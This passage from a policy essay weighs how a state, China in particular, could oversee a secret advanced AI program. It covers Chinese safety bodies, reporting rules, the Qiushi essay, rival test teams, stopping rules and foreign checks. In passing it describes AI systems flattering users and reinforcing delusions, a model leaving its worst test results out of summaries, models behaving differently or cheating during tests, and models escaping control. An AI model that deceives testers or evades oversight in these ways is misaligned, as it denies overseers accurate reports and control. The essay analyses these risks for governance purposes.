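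The article is from 2022, before chatbots became common. Chatbots can also reinforce a user's false beliefs. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* quotes the researcher Moore as saying that chatbots often dismiss evidence against a user's delusions and present the delusions positively. Marcus, in *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, describes a Princeton study that found flattering AI could lead people to beliefs far from reality. Both sources concern ordinary users, whereas a head of state has advisers who can contradict the chatbot, though they may be afraid to.

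In a secret program, the laboratory might use the new model to summarize the model's own safety tests. A model that deceives its testers could also leave the worst results out of the summary, so the leader would need people, or at least a different model, to read the original results.

### Chinese AI safety bodies

China has several bodies that could do some of this work. The China AI Safety and Development Association began in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Its Chinese name describes it as a research network.

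A newer group, which first met in March 2026, is closer to a technical inspectorate. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab. *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organization Concordia AI, lists the vice chairs, who come from the national computer emergency response center, the state research institute CAICT, a police ministry institute and a national center for evaluating information technology security. These people could understand a worrying test result much better than a party secretary. But the vice chairs all work for state-controlled bodies, so the group still has the problem of shared dependence.

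Concordia AI also tests models itself and publishes the results. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, according to the list of recent issues in its *AI Safety in China*. China therefore has some published criticism of the safety of AI models, at least those that an organization like Concordia AI can obtain, which would not include a secret model.

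### What developers have to report

As of early November 2026, China had no national law devoted to AI. Caixin reported that the planning agency promised on November 3 to speed up work on a comprehensive one. In the meantime, developers follow general laws, technical standards and guidelines.

Chinese guidelines from September 2025 grade AI incidents by severity and describe how to respond, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law adds no binding duties. Under joint guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. Those guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers may hire outsiders to assess their systems, but Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic supports, according to The Straits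 Times.

Ordinary software flaws fall under stricter rules. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. The rules also forbid giving unpublished flaws to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. The government therefore learns of flaws quickly, but foreign experts who might check its response may not learn of them at all. The rules may not cover a model that behaves differently during tests, and a developer who didn't want to report this behavior could argue that they don't.

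The government's description of the risks has become more direct. In 2024 the first edition of its AI safety framework said that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and seek power. The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on September 14. Its preface says that AI is already showing signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its development will outpace their ability to predict and control it. TC260, a standards committee, wrote the framework with help from companies in the industry, under the guidance of the internet regulator.

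Not all officials treat the danger as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes an earlier report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. But Zheng Nanning, a scientist who has briefed the Politburo on AI, warned at a 2025 Shanghai conference that self-improving AI could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

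### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. The author writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in what AI can do, they might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The author adds that ordinary assessments cannot easily predict the limits of advanced agents, and that no single country can manage these risks alone.

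*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in an outlet this authoritative. It also cautions that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

The essay's remedies are milder than its warning. The author wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but does not propose letting outsiders inspect Chinese laboratories or protecting employees who report a danger. The author recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

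The essay could still make internal warnings easier. An engineer who writes that a model is escaping human constraints can now quote the party's own journal, which makes the concern harder to dismiss as foreign alarmism. The quotation would help less if the engineer named a model that the leader had praised.

### What is known about secret programs

Public information about Chinese AI mostly concerns models that companies have released. It does not show whether the army or state security is secretly training a more capable model, or what rules would apply to one. A government laboratory could download an open model and continue training it in private. This would need far less computing power than training a model from scratch, so there might be no large new data center for foreign satellites to photograph.

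Ordinary companies also have unreleased models, so a model can be secret from everyone who might criticize it without being part of a military project. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, both OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure from employees who reportedly fear that internal models are becoming too powerful to release safely.

### Secrecy in democracies

American employees' fears reached the press, and after the Hugging Face attack members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened. These are advantages over a system in which one leader can silence every channel. But democracies also hide dangers, as Britain did after the Windscale reactor fire, and they punish insiders. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, after hearings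 that examined his opposition to a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. Other scientists with clearances could see that they too might be punished for an unwelcome opinion.

The same problem affects AI. In 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models but decided not to publish it, according to Hiscott and her coauthors. Asia Society describes the government's new evaluation process as classified, voluntary and incomplete. An American insider who thought these tests were too weak would have trouble explaining why without revealing secrets.

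A secret program in a democracy might therefore be no safer at first. The main difference is that a president usually controls fewer of the people who could later expose the mistake. Opposition politicians can hold hearings and judges can order the release of documents, but the model may already have caused harm by then.

### Rival teams and protected reports

A leader could pay a second technical team, from a different ministry, to look for faults in the first team's model. The second team would need full access, and its members' promotions would have to depend on what they found. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to a similar arrangement in 2026, in which each would stress-test the other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

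Rivals have a reason to look hard for problems, which makes them especially useful against a deceptive model. They also have a reason to exaggerate, so a third group might have to settle disputes. If the leader is already committed, both teams may decide to agree with him, so a second team would be most useful before he has chosen a favorite.

Protected reporting would let a tester write to Beijing without going through the laboratory's director. China already pays people for the first report of a major disease outbreak and could do the same for AI. Testers would probably not trust a promise of protection until they had seen it protect someone who accused a powerful director. The party's October 2026 resolution bans improper criticism of the center, which gives them little reason for confidence.

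A stopping rule might work better. Before training starts, the leader would decide which test results should pause the work and give someone outside the laboratory the power to pause it. China already plans for natural disasters by defining levels of severity in advance. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets its own threshold for an AI catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage, in line with the top severity level for natural disasters. A secret program would need a rule that paused work after a bad test result, before any damage occurred.

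In the arithmetic above, a stopping rule lowers *c* because the leader makes the decision before he has a success to defend. If the rule cut the chance of total silence from 60% to 40%, it would help about as much as the outside channel with a 30% chance. The leader could still cancel the rule, but his colleagues would know he had done so.

### Foreign and joint checks

Foreign inspectors do not need promotions from Beijing, so in principle they are the best answer to shared dependence. There is some support for working with them. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out shared research priorities for AI safety, and its committee includes Zhou Bowen and other leading Chinese scientists as well as Western ones. Zhou has also suggested that countries recognize each other's test results. On November 20, 2026, the day after meeting Xi, Donald Trump said the two countries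 would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short account of the meeting adds little detail.

Su and Jia (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, warn that simple comparisons between AI and nuclear control overlook important differences between the technologies. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a storeroom, but a laboratory can copy a model's weights onto another computer and show the inspectors only the original. Inspectors also visit the sites a government declares, and a government would not declare a secret program. Inspecting large data centers, which are hard to hide, would be more practical than inspecting the models inside them.

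The United States and China could share warnings without inspecting each other. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues for direct channels through which American and Chinese companies and researchers could exchange safety information. An American laboratory that found a new way for models to cheat on tests could tell a Chinese one what to look for without learning anything about the Chinese model. This would therefore be much easier to agree on than an inspection.

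China could go further by developing its safety tests for a secret model in public. Chinese and foreign researchers would try the tests on open models such as Kimi K3 and publish the ways a model could cheat. Cleared staff would then run the improved tests on the secret model and report to an authority outside the laboratory with the power to stop the program. This would let outside researchers replicate the tests, which a closed review does not allow, without revealing the secret model's weights or abilities. Foreign researchers still could not confirm that the staff had run the tests honestly. The laboratory would also have to keep some test questions private so that the model could not learn the answers during training.
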